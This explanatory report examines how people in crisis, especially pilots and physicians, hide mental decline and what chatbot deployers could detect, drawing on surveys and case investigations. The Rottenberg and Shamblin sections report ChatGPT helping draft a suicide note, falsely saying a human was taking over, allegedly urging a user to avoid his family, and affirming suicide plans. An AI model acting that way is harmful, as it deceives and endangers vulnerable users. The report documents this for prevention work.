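# Detecting users in psychological crisis when high performers conceal decline

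## Why people who still perform well can be in crisis unnoticed

Some people keep doing demanding work well while their mental health fails, and nobody around them notices. A surgeon can operate safely, and a pilot can pass every check flight, during months of sleeplessness, evening drinking or thoughts of suicide. Colleagues see the good work, but the same person may describe these problems to a chatbot, so the company that runs it may have evidence that employers, relatives and doctors lack. Medicine and aviation have dealt with hidden illness since the 1970s because a doctor or pilot who conceals it may endanger other people. Both professions have built programs to find such colleagues and get them treated.

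Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst whose family made her case public, died by suicide in February 2025. According to *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report republished by MPR News, her parents knew that she was anxious and slept badly, but at first they attributed this to job hunting. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Her suicidal thoughts were in her ChatGPT log, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages and also covered recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. Rottenberg was between jobs by then, but Alisa Duran, a physician, was at a high point in her career. She directed a hospital's training program for new doctors and drank after work to calm her anxiety. Her colleagues had no idea, she said in the American College of Physicians' *Prevent, recognize impairment* (2019). Duran noticed the signs herself and took about two months'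 leave for treatment.

### Crisis, concealment and impairment

A psychological crisis is a period in which distress exceeds a person's ability to cope. It can involve suicidal thinking, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), mania (abnormally high energy with poor judgment) or severe depression. But many of the episodes people call a crisis involve no suicidal thinking. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis. Forty percent traced the episode to trouble with another person or the loss of one, 28% to a worsening condition and 25% to feeling generally overwhelmed. Only four people described active suicidal thinking at the time, so software that looked only for that would probably have missed most of the group.

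Concealment means deliberately hiding symptoms, treatment or substance use from people who could act on them. A person can conceal treatment while benefiting from it. A researcher who surveys US pilots wrote in Scientific American that some get care outside the ordinary health system so that it leaves no record.

Impairment is the inability to do one's job safely because of illness or substance use. The Federation of State Physician Health Programs' *Physician Illness, Disability, and Impairment* distinguishes it from illness because every impaired doctor is ill, but many ill doctors are not impaired. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Policy on Physician Illness and Impairment* (May 2021, according to the American Society of Addiction Medicine, 2021) adds that impairment depends on the job. A tremor may prevent a surgeon from working safely but not affect a psychiatrist's work. Impairment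 also changes over time, and illness typically comes before it, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Impaired and Clinically Deficient Physicians* (2019).

People in crisis can keep performing well for a long time because they protect their work at the expense of the rest of their lives. Chwen-Yuen Angie Chen, an addiction specialist at Stanford, told ACP that family life often suffers first and that "it has to get fairly dysfunctional before the workplace is affected." This is a clinician's impression, but some program records are consistent with it. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) reports 159 detected incidents of substance misuse among doctors under monitoring, only 10 of which happened during medical practice. Those doctors knew that a monitor might visit their workplace unannounced, which may have reduced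 the number of incidents there.

The usual workplace warning signs, such as errors, irregular hours and complaints from patients, are mostly signs of impairment. An employer who waits for these signs will notice illness late, and will miss anyone who falls ill but never becomes impaired.

### Why people hide it

Money and the pilot's license come up in almost every account. US pilots cannot fly without a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MPR News (2023) reported that Troy Merritt, a first officer at United Airlines, hesitated to seek treatment for worsening anxiety and depression because he faced "months to years out of work," and that this prospect made both conditions worse. Brian Wittke, a 41-year-old Delta Air Lines pilot, resisted his mother's pleas to get help for depression because he feared losing his license. He died by suicide in June 2022. His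 mother told the story to Reuters, and The Standard carried the report. Reuters interviewed three dozen pilots, medical experts and industry officials, according to The Independent's *Pilot suicide exposes hidden mental health crisis in aviation*. Those interviews are enough to show that the fear exists, but not how common it is.

A pilot who expects never to fly again after disclosing a health issue is probably wrong about the odds. The FAA's *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation* puts final denials at 0.1 to 0.2% of applicants who disclose a health issue and complete the process. That figure excludes applicants who give up partway, and the FAA acknowledges that approval can take a lot of time and money, so a pilot who expects a long and expensive wait may well be right. The FAA now requires pilots to be stable on certain medications for three months, a shorter period than before. Even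 so, an official quoted by the National Business Aviation Association in March 2026 called trust "probably the biggest barrier" (NBAA, 2026).

Physicians face the same problem when they apply for licenses, hospital posts and malpractice insurance. The applications often ask about past diagnoses and treatment, and the Federation of State Medical Boards accepts that such questions discourage doctors from getting care. People outside the licensed professions can face equally concrete consequences. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay.

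Professional identity also makes it harder to admit to a problem. Most pilots see flying as part of who they are, so a threat to their medical certificate feels like a threat to the self, and many stay silent, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Many doctors dislike seeing themselves as patients.

Stigma makes people ashamed as well as afraid of what others think. Rottenberg's mother told NPR that her daughter "radiated competency" and saw falling apart as proof of failure. A related motive is the wish to spare others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% turned to AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry someone, about twice the share who could not afford professional help (30.7%). Most of these people (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Shame may also be one reason people find software attractive. *Talking to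 a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and Malgaroli, 2026) found that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, rated it most helpful when shame or poor access had kept them from psychotherapy. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, employs the lead researcher, and the ratings come only from people who chose to use the product.

People in crisis may also not recognize that they are ill. A person in a manic episode often feels better than ever, someone with psychosis may mistake a delusion for a discovery, and someone with severe depression may believe their low opinion of themselves is accurate. The people around them learn as little as if they were deliberately hiding a problem. Milder misjudgments are harder to identify. Among the 202 adults whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 27.7% had turned to AI partly because they thought their concern was not serious enough for a professional.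 About half of the whole sample had had suicidal thoughts within the year, so some of the people in that 27.7% probably underestimated their problem, though the published figures do not show which ones.

Finally, capable people expect to cope, and for a while they often do. *Beyond Endurance*, a survey of 1,362 aviation professionals, found that many relied on exercise, conversations with peers and their own stress management because they distrusted formal support. These methods help some people, but they also let a person put off treatment for as long as they perform well, because each good month at work seems to confirm that the methods are enough.

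Philip Masters of the college told ACP that doctors who suspect a colleague is impaired often say nothing because they fear professional consequences, a damaged relationship or being wrong.

### The programs that medicine and aviation built

A physician health program is a US state-level body that evaluates, refers and monitors physicians with substance use or mental health problems, but does not treat them. As McLellan and colleagues describe the process for substance use, a colleague, hospital or licensing board refers the doctor, and a formal evaluation establishes whether there is a problem. If there is, the doctor signs a contract to complete treatment and, typically, five years of monitoring with random drug tests. While the doctor keeps to the contract, the program protects their privacy by taking no further action and making no further report. It reports serious breaches to the licensing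 board, and this threat to their license gives doctors a reason to comply.

HIMS, the Human Intervention Motivation Study, is the equivalent for US airline pilots with substance problems. Despite its name, it has been a working program since 1974, run jointly by airlines, pilots' unions and the FAA. Trained peers and managers steer a pilot toward evaluation and treatment. Specially trained doctors then monitor the pilot's recovery and support the application to fly again. The program aims to return pilots to the cockpit under supervision, which gives them a reason to come forward.

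Pilots must pass an aeromedical examination to keep flying, in some cases every six months (*Many Pilots Say They Are Reluctant To Disclose Mental Health Issues*). An aeromedical examiner, a doctor authorized to certify pilots as medically fit to fly, examines the pilot and reviews a health history the pilot has filled in. Since no blood test reveals depression, much of the psychiatric part depends on what the pilot chooses to report. Pilots don't have to tell the FAA about therapy until their next application (FAA, *Therapy Psychotherapy And Counseling FAQs For Pilots And ATCS*). A pilot with a disqualifying condition can still receive a certificate with special terms, called a "special issuance." Since August 2026, examiners can renew some of these themselves for pilots with anxiety, depression and related conditions (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*).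 In September, the US Senate passed two bills meant to reduce stigma and clarify which medications pilots may take (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*).

### Three kinds of deployer

A deployer is an organization that makes an AI system available to users. Its options for responding to a crisis depend on the signals it has and the referrals it can make. A signal is anything the deployer can observe that suggests a crisis is more or less likely. A referral is any step that connects a person to human help, from showing a helpline number to contacting someone else.

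A consumer chatbot company such as OpenAI can see what users write, at what hour and how often, sometimes over many months. But it usually knows little about their lives offline. It cannot tell whether a user who claims to be a surgeon is one, or whether that surgeon's work has changed. OpenAI lets adult ChatGPT users name a trusted contact, whom staff may alert after reviewing a worrying conversation, but the suicide prevention researcher Holly Wilcox told NPR that a user can avoid the alert by opening another account.

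The maker of an app built on another company's model sees only what happens inside its app, but it may know more than the model's supplier about who its users are. The maker of an app for pilots, for example, knows its users' profession. The app maker designs the screens, the sign-up questions and the route to a counselor, while the model's behavior depends largely on the supplier, which may see the text without knowing who wrote it. *Digital Copilots*, by Zheng, Chawla and Perkins, suggests that chatbots could give pilots an anonymous outlet that avoids the stigma of formal care, although nobody has yet run a trial in aviation. But anonymity also limits how the app maker can respond, because it can show a helpline number but cannot ask anyone to check on a user whose name it does not know.

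An employer that gives staff an AI assistant knows each user's name, manager and schedule, and can often read the logs. It can arrange leave or offer a peer support program, a confidential service in which trained colleagues help a worker and guide them to care. But it also decides their pay and duties, so many people hide their decline from it. A worker who fears losing a license has little reason to confide in the company's software, so the employer may have only indirect signals, such as a change in working hours. Some professions address this fear with a safe harbor, a rule that protects people who seek help from being reported or punished for it, but workers who confide in an employer's assistant have no such protection unless someone creates it.

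### How to read a detector's results

Four quantities describe how well any method finds people in crisis. The base rate is the share of a population that is in crisis. Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom the method flags, and specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in crisis, and it matters most to whoever must act on an alert.

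If 20 of 1,000 users are in crisis (a base rate of 2%), a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 16 of them and miss four. It would also flag 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. Only 16 of the 65 people flagged would be in crisis, a positive predictive value of about 25%. About three in four alerts would therefore be false, even though the sensitivity and specificity both sound high.

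Concealment makes this worse. If ten of the 20 write nothing that reveals a crisis, and the detector catches eight of the other ten, sensitivity falls to 40%. The 49 false alarms remain, so only about one alert in seven is correct.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigators who reconstruct a disaster, such as the 2015 Germanwings crash, can establish who knew what and when. But because they start from a bad outcome, they cannot tell how often the same warning signs appear without a disaster following. A single case also cannot show what would have happened under different circumstances. Rottenberg's mother believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached friends, family or her therapist. Testing that idea requires a randomized experiment. Researchers tend to exclude people in acute danger from such experiments for ethical and practical reasons,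 so the findings may not apply to them.

Anonymous surveys include people no program has identified and are the best source on how common concealment is, but they depend on honest answers and on who agrees to take part. Program records contain audited facts such as test results and license status, but only for people who came to a program's attention. McLellan and colleagues warn that the charts they used missed less obvious harms, and they had no continuing records for the 102 of their 904 doctors who had moved out of their program's area.

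Tests of detection software measure its sensitivity and specificity against some standard of who is in crisis. If that standard is based on what people have openly written, someone who successfully hides a crisis is classed as healthy, and the test counts the software as correct when it doesn't flag them. Systems already in use encounter people in real danger, but the companies that run them decide what to publish. OpenAI told NPR that adoption of its trusted contact feature was good but gave no figures.

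## What case investigations found

On March 24, 2015, the 27-year-old co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately crashed the aircraft in the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. Instructors and examiners had rated him above standard, and nobody who flew with him in the preceding months reported any concern about his behavior. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs his medical history. At several points, a different decision or one more message might have kept him from flying.

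### Germanwings flight 9525

Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, accepted the co-pilot for training in 2008, and its aeromedical center gave him an unrestricted medical certificate that April. In August he developed a severe depression with suicidal thoughts, and in November he broke off his training. When he applied to renew his certificate in April 2009, he disclosed on the form that he had been in the hospital. The center withheld the certificate until July, when his own psychiatrist reported a full recovery and a psychiatrist working for the center agreed. The new certificate would become invalid if he relapsed into depression.

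BEA considers this a missed opportunity, though not a decisive one. The center issued the certificate shortly after he stopped taking medication, and German rules at the time let it do so without consulting the national licensing authority. But the authority would have had the same documents and might well have agreed. In 2010 the FAA at first refused him a private pilot's medical certificate, then issued one after reading translated reports from the psychiatrist and psychotherapist who had treated him. The condition attached to the center's certificate was a greater weakness, because it did not require regular assessments by a psychiatrist or shorten the interval between examinations.

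Every year from 2010 to 2014, examiners who knew about the earlier depression talked with him, observed his behavior and found nothing worrying. They may have missed nothing, because his new symptoms apparently began in December 2014, about five months after his last examination. His certificate was valid until August 2015.

That December the co-pilot consulted a number of private doctors about his eyesight and sleep. Several eye specialists found no physical cause for his vision problems. The table combines BEA's medical chronology with his roster to show what followed. BEA identifies the private doctors only by letter.

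| Date in 2015 | Doctor | What the doctor did | What reached the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Physician B | Wrote a sick note for eight days | Nothing |
| February 17 | Physician C | Referred him to a psychotherapist and psychiatrist for a psychosomatic disorder and an anxiety disorder | Nothing |
| February 22 | Physician C | Wrote a sick note for three days | Roster shows sick leave, February 22–24 |
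| February 24 | Psychiatrist | Prescribed an antidepressant | Nothing |
| March 9 | Physician D | Wrote a sick note, end date unknown | Nothing |
| March 10 | Physician C | Referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis | Nothing |
| March 12 | Physician C | Wrote a sick note for 19 days | Nothing |
| March 16 | Psychiatrist | Prescribed further antidepressant and sleeping medication | Nothing |
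| March 18 | Physician E | Wrote a sick note for five days | Roster shows sick leave, March 16–22 |

The 19-day note covered the day of the crash. Counting an earlier note from November 24, the doctors wrote six sick notes, of which the airline could have received at most three. The BEA counts six documented periods of sickness and 35 days of flying in the last three months, although its monthly figures add up to 35 only if the count starts on December 1. Neither his colleagues nor his manager noticed that he was unwell. A pilot may fly with the same colleague only a few times, which makes a gradual change hard to see.

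European rules required him to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner as soon as he knew he was unfit. BEA gives three possible reasons why he did not. The first is his illness. He had probably lost touch with reality to some degree, and a person in that state may be unable to judge his own fitness. The second is money. He had borrowed about €41,000 toward his €60,000 share of the training costs. Insurance would have paid him a single sum of €58,799 if he became permanently unfit, but nothing would have replaced his salary. In a December 2014 email, he mentioned that the condition on his certificate made it hard to buy more cover. That condition was meant to protect passengers from a relapse, but by making insurance harder to get, it increased the financial loss he faced if he reported one. The third reason is that losing his license would have destroyed his ambitions in a profession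 that people usually enter out of a passion for flying.

These explanations call for different remedies. Better insurance may persuade a pilot to disclose an illness if he is weighing the consequences, but it does little for one who can no longer weigh them. The evidence is mixed on which description fits him better. He knew he was unwell, since he went to so many doctors, and the investigators infer from an email to his psychiatrist that he understood the risks of his medication. But his relatives and private doctors exercised their right to refuse interviews. Most of the experts BEA consulted thought the limited records were consistent with psychotic depression, but they could not rule out other illnesses or a personality disorder.

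The doctors had legal reasons to stay silent. A German doctor who unlawfully disclosed a patient's secret risked up to a year in prison. The criminal code excused anyone who acted to avert an imminent danger, but it did not define "imminent danger", so each doctor would have had to decide alone whether a pilot with a possible psychosis posed one. BEA thinks they probably saw reporting him as riskier than staying silent, particularly for themselves. They urged him to get more help and wrote sick notes, probably assuming that he would stay at home, but the notes could keep him from flying only if the airline received them.

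Physician C had the most complete information about the pilot. Within four weeks, this doctor had referred him for anxiety, recommended hospital treatment and written the longest sick note. His doctors probably knew he was a pilot. Lufthansa's medical center knew about his depression in 2008 but not his new symptoms, and the airline knew that he flew well and had been absent a few times. The licensing authority could not have matched his name to his medical history even from its own files, because one department received medical reports without names, another received certificates with names, and the two could not lawfully compare their records. Germanwings pilots could also call a confidential peer support program, but the investigators found no record that he did. European rules have since required airlines to provide programs of this kind.

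A more thorough psychiatric examination for every pilot would probably not have helped. Specialists told BEA that nobody can predict the onset of a sudden psychosis and that tests can fail when a person hides symptoms. They also expected mass testing to ground healthy pilots awaiting unnecessary checks. The investigators instead recommended planned follow-up for pilots with a psychiatric history, which included the co-pilot. But even a specialist who examined him in July 2014 might have found him well, so follow-up would have had to happen more than once a year.

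### Joseph Emerson

The Germanwings crash investigators also suggested telling pilots' families about support groups, because relatives may notice what colleagues miss. The wife of Joseph Emerson, a 44-year-old Alaska Airlines pilot, did notice. On October 22, 2023, Emerson was flying home off duty in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air plane when he said "I'm not OK" and began pulling two emergency handles that cut off fuel to the engines. The pilots stopped him before he had pulled them all the way, and they landed safely in Portland, Oregon.

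Emerson had become depressed after his closest friend died in 2018, and his condition worsened each year around the anniversary. His wife, Sarah Stretch, said she had suggested talking to someone and asked about medication. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Pilot accused of trying to shut down plane engines* (2023), he replied that they had a mortgage to pay and he could not be out of work. Accounts differ on whether a professional also knew. Jefferson Public Radio reported that he meditated and tried to work on himself rather than seek professional help. According to The Chronicle's description of a 2024 documentary, his therapist raised the possibility of seeing a psychiatrist for antidepressants, but Emerson declined because he believed he could not fly while taking them.

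He also drank to treat his depression and now considers himself an alcoholic, he said in ABC News' *Former Alaska Airlines pilot who tried to shut down engines in-flight*. Two days before the flight, he took psychedelic mushrooms with the group at a weekend in memory of his friend. His wife learned of it only afterward and was shocked. He had not slept for 40 hours when he boarded. During the flight he contacted a friend, who texted back suggesting breathing exercises.

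His wife therefore knew about the depression but not the drug. The friends he was with that weekend knew about the drug and presumably the grief. His employer had trusted him enough to make him its safety representative at San Francisco's airport. The friends had the most recent information, but they could have prevented the incident only if one of them had realized he would be sitting in a cockpit and warned the airline. His wife could have reported the depression years earlier, but that would have cost him the income he was afraid to lose.

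The hidden depression may not have caused the incident. Emerson says he believed he was dreaming and pulled the handles to wake himself. CBS News' *Joseph Emerson, off-duty pilot who tried to cut plane's engines midflight* reports that his lawyers attributed this to a disorder that made the mushrooms' effects last for days, and that the judge called those prolonged effects a danger central to the case. Treatment might have kept him from drinking and taking the mushrooms, but a questionnaire that correctly identified his depression would not have predicted two days of delusion.

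Prosecutors first charged Emerson with 83 counts of attempted murder, which a grand jury reduced to endangerment. On September 5, 2025, he pleaded no contest to the state charges and guilty to a federal charge of interfering with a flight crew. According to the Multnomah County District Attorney's *Former Alaska Airlines Pilot Pleads No Contest* (2025), the state judge sentenced him to 50 days in jail with credit for time served, five years' probation and 664 hours of community service, eight for each person he had endangered. In November a federal judge added three years of supervised release but no time in custody. Prosecutors had asked for a year in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Off-duty pilot who tried to cut a flight's engines midair* (2025).

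### Sophie Rottenberg

The co-pilot's doctors and Emerson's wife could each have phoned someone to raise the alarm, but Sophie Rottenberg told the most important facts about her crisis to ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025).

Rottenberg used a widely shared prompt to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She wrote that she sometimes had suicidal thoughts. Around early November 2024, she wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because it would destroy her family. She added that she was seeing a therapist but was not being truthful with her, and that she did not intend to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts. She had stated a plan, a date and her intention to conceal it, so a deployer could have detected this crisis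 without subtle analysis of her sleep or vocabulary.

ChatGPT urged Rottenberg to contact someone immediately. At various times it also recommended professional help, a safety plan, a list of emergency contacts and the 988 crisis line. The advice was sound, but it left every step to her. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have discussed the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to confide in her therapist.

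ChatGPT also helped with the note Rottenberg left her parents. NPR reports that it refused twice before writing the note at her third request, while Reiley's essay says Rottenberg asked it to improve a note. In both accounts, Rottenberg gave the software about as clear a warning as a deployer can expect.

In December, two months before she died, she told her parents that she was suicidal, according to The New York Times, although the title of NPR's report says that she told no one except ChatGPT. She described the crisis to them as temporary and told them not to worry. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had already helped her find a therapist. But her reassurances were believable because she had no history of mental illness, and her parents did not know about the plan she had described a month earlier.

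ChatGPT's log contained Rottenberg's plan and her admission that she was misleading her therapist, her parents had heard a softened version, and the therapist, by Reiley's account, did not know she was suicidal. Only Rottenberg was in touch with all three. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI read the conversations while she was alive, and the company introduced its trusted contact feature only in May 2026. Her parents chose not to sue. In 2025 OpenAI said it was developing automated tools to detect distress more effectively, but better detection would not have been enough for a user who had already stated her plan.

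Reiley asks whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to someone who could have intervened. She also thinks her daughter may have hidden her worst thoughts from her therapist because the therapist could have had her committed to a hospital. If so, her daughter might also have hidden them from a chatbot that could report them.

### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23, after completing a master's degree at Texas A&M University that May. His parents were already alarmed by the time he began to write about suicide. The fullest account is *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, a CNN investigation by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, who reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT and excerpts from thousands more. Other details come only from his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI.

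At Thanksgiving in 2024, Shamblin's parents found him overweight, withdrawn and defensive. Like Rottenberg's parents, they blamed his job search. He told them he was sending out many applications, but he admitted in the note he left that he had never applied for a job. By June he had stopped answering his family. His phone's location showed that he had not left his apartment for days, and when its battery died, his father asked the police to check on him. On June 17, officers broke down the door and found Shamblin, who said he had not heard them knock because he was wearing headphones. He called his parents and apologized.

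According to one of the family's lawyers, he had first hinted to ChatGPT that he was having suicidal thoughts fifteen days earlier. Neither the officers in the room with him nor his parents on the phone knew this. In the four cases, this was the moment when a single message could most easily have changed what people did next. His parents were worried, had already called for help, and were speaking to someone who could have taken him to a doctor. The information was on OpenAI's systems, but no one there is known to have seen it.

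ChatGPT's responses were inconsistent. On June 2 it encouraged him to call 988, but deep in a long message praising his openness. In early July it told him that a human was taking over the conversation, but when he asked whether that was possible, it replied that the message appeared automatically and that it could not transfer him. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to avoid his family, for example by telling him the day after the police visit that he did not owe his parents a quick reply. According to the complaint, he also told ChatGPT that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, which a deployer could check against its own records.

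On his last night, he wrote openly about his plans for more than four hours. Kuznia and colleagues found that ChatGPT mostly responded with affirmation, occasionally suggested he could change his mind, and gave him a crisis line number only after about four and a half hours.

His parents sued in November 2025. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT more humanlike without adequate safeguards, and that the chatbot deepened their son's isolation and "goaded" him into suicide. Their claims include wrongful death, defective design and a negligence claim based on manslaughter, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, which represents the family. OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that an October update had made ChatGPT better at recognizing distress and guiding people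 toward support.

In another case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI denied in its court filing that ChatGPT caused his death and said that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If that count is right, ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger, but repeating the advice was not enough to keep him safe.

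### Hindsight and the missing survivors

Knowing how these cases ended makes the early signs look clearer than they were. In December 2014, an eye specialist saw a patient whose blurred vision had no physical cause. Two sets of parents saw an adult child who was anxious or withdrawn while apparently looking for work. Many people fit those descriptions and never come to serious harm. But a possible psychosis in a working airline pilot and a suicide plan with a date were alarming at the time to anyone who knew about them.

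OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users each week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculated that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Journalists and courts do not know about most of these people. Families search chat logs after a death, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice to call 988 and recovers has little reason to publish the conversation. The Rottenberg and Shamblin cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to, or how many similar users an alert would have helped.

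Aviation records are also incomplete. When BEA looked for earlier incidents like the Germanwings crash, it found that people were reluctant to report them and that court proceedings blocked access to some medical records. Pilots who hide an illness and land safely are even less likely to appear in the records. The investigators cite a US telephone advisory service that took calls between 1992 and 1997 from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised antidepressants. About 60% said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, and another 15% planned to take it without telling the FAA. Together, these roughly 900 pilots intended to hide their illness or its treatment, and there is no record of how they fared.

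Better figures exist for pilots whose treatment was known to the authorities. Australia has allowed pilots to fly on antidepressants since 1987, and researchers there compared 481 medical certificate holders who took them with a matched group who did not. The first group had 18 accidents and the second 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The result may not apply to pilots who keep their illness secret.

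## What surveys show about how much people hide

A survey cannot count hidden illness directly, because someone who hides it from an employer may also hide it from a researcher. Researchers therefore compare answers people give under their own names with anonymous answers. If more people report symptoms anonymously, the difference is a rough measure of concealment. It is a good measure only when the same people answer the same questions at about the same time, because otherwise it also reflects who took part and what they were asked.

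### Airline pilots

Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, ran an anonymous web survey of airline pilots in the months after the Germanwings crash. Of the 1,848 who answered the questions about depression, 233 (12.6%) scored above the threshold for depression. Seventy-five (4.1%) had thought in the past two weeks that they would be better off dead or about hurting themselves. Pasha and Stokes (2018), in *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, reviewed 20 studies and found the lowest rate of depression, 1.9%, in a New Zealand survey that was not anonymous. Its 595 pilots had filled in a medical questionnaire when they renewed their medical certificates.

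The anonymous rate is 6.6 times the named one. The New Zealand pilots had an obvious reason to keep quiet, but the two surveys also measured different things. Wu and colleagues used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. A pilot can score above its threshold without ever seeing a doctor. Only 3.1% of pilots in the same survey said they had ever been diagnosed with depression. Medical history forms mostly collect diagnoses, so 3.1% may be the fairer comparison with 1.9%, and using it lowers the ratio to 1.6.

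The 12.6% also includes pilots who were not depressed. PHQ-9 scores run from 0 to 27, and at the usual threshold of 10 the questionnaire has a sensitivity and a specificity of 88%. Even in a group of 1,848 people without depression, 12% (222 people) would therefore reach the threshold, only 11 fewer than the survey found. The true number of depressed pilots is probably well above 11, because the questionnaire was designed for patients and may raise fewer false alarms among healthy workers. But flying itself adds points for poor sleep and tiredness, because pilots work at night and cross time zones. About a quarter of the pilots slept badly on more than half the days, and about as many felt tired that often, but only 5.6% felt down or hopeless that often.

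The results also depend on who took part. Wu and colleagues recruited through unions, airlines, newsletters and postcards, and only about half of the 3,485 people who opened the survey finished it. They suspect that severely depressed pilots were the least likely to complete a 30-minute questionnaire, which would make the overall rate too low. Pilots with a history of mental illness may have been keener to take part, which would make it too high, although the invitation described a study of pilots' health in general. Among pilots who opened the survey in Asia, 22.5% scored above the threshold, compared with 10.9% elsewhere, so a different mix of countries could change the overall rate substantially even if pilots answered just as honestly.

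Two later anonymous surveys in Europe found similar rates. For *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (2025), Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues emailed every member of the main French pilots' union in 2022 and analyzed 1,220 replies, from roughly a fifth of the membership. Using a different questionnaire, they found that 13.1% had depressive symptoms and 4.2% passed a stricter threshold. Only 2.7% reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. For *Determining the Causes of Mental Health Issues in Airline Pilots* (2026), Schad, Knueppel and Pfoertner at the University of Cologne used the PHQ-9 and found 10.4% above the threshold and 3.2% with suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. They could analyze only 277 of 545 completed surveys, mainly because the others lacked answers to key questions, and they collected the responses soon after the pandemic had cost many pilots their jobs.

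All three surveys recruited volunteers through unions and could share the same bias, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Anonymous surveys do not always find rates this high. Pasha and Stokes also describe one of 755 Brazilian pilots that found common mental disorders, including anxiety, in only 6.7%.

Pilots with symptoms did not report flying much worse than other pilots. In the Cologne sample, those above the depression threshold rated their performance at 22.2 points out of 30 on average, and the others rated theirs at 23.8. In the 2015 survey, only 78 pilots said their symptoms made it very or extremely difficult to work, manage at home or get along with people, so at least half of the 233 pilots above the threshold reported less difficulty than that. Nobody checked these ratings against training records, and pilots may overrate themselves. *Barriers and Facilitators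 to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review, cites evidence that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. Some illness therefore probably goes unreported because pilots don't recognize it, rather than because they hide it.

### What pilots and doctors say they withhold

William Hoffman, a neurologist who studies aviation medicine, and six colleagues surveyed 3,765 US pilots online. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the Air Line Pilots Association, reports that 2,111 of them (56.1%) had at some time avoided health care, mainly because they feared losing their medical certificates. According to General Aviation News (2023), the behaviors the researchers listed included seeking informal medical advice, flying with a new symptom that needed evaluation, not disclosing a prescription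 drug, and misrepresenting or withholding information on a health questionnaire.

The 56.1% is too broad to serve as a rate of hidden psychological crisis. It covers physical illness, includes pilots who do not work for airlines, and counts anyone who ever did one of these things, such as a pilot who once asked a friend about chest pain to keep it off the record. The share who misrepresented or withheld information, 26.8% or 994 pilots, comes closer to concealment as defined earlier. Some published accounts put this share near 46%, but ALPA gives the actual count. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* reports that 42.5% of the 264 military pilots in the sample had withheld information at an aeromedical screening. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can verify the answers, as Air & Space Forces Magazine points out.

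In the French survey, the most anxious pilots were the most likely to say they would hide symptoms. Overall, 28.3% of the pilots did not want to tell their aeromedical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificates. Among pilots who answered the question, 27% of those without anxiety symptoms would hide symptoms from the examiner, compared with 50% of those with a suspected anxiety disorder and 68% of those whose scores indicated a definite one. An examiner who relies on what pilots disclose will therefore miss more of the anxious ones than the overall figure suggests. Of the whole sample, 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, though answering a hypothetical question did not commit them to doing so.

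Between 1990 and 2001, laboratory tests found antidepressants in the bodies of 61 US pilots killed in civil aviation accidents. Pasha and Stokes report that of the 59 with medical records in the FAA's database, 52 (88%) had not disclosed a psychological condition. The FAA did not then approve these drugs for pilots, so disclosure could have ended a flying career. The test results do not show how many living pilots took antidepressants, but unlike survey answers, they do not depend on pilots' willingness to admit taking them.

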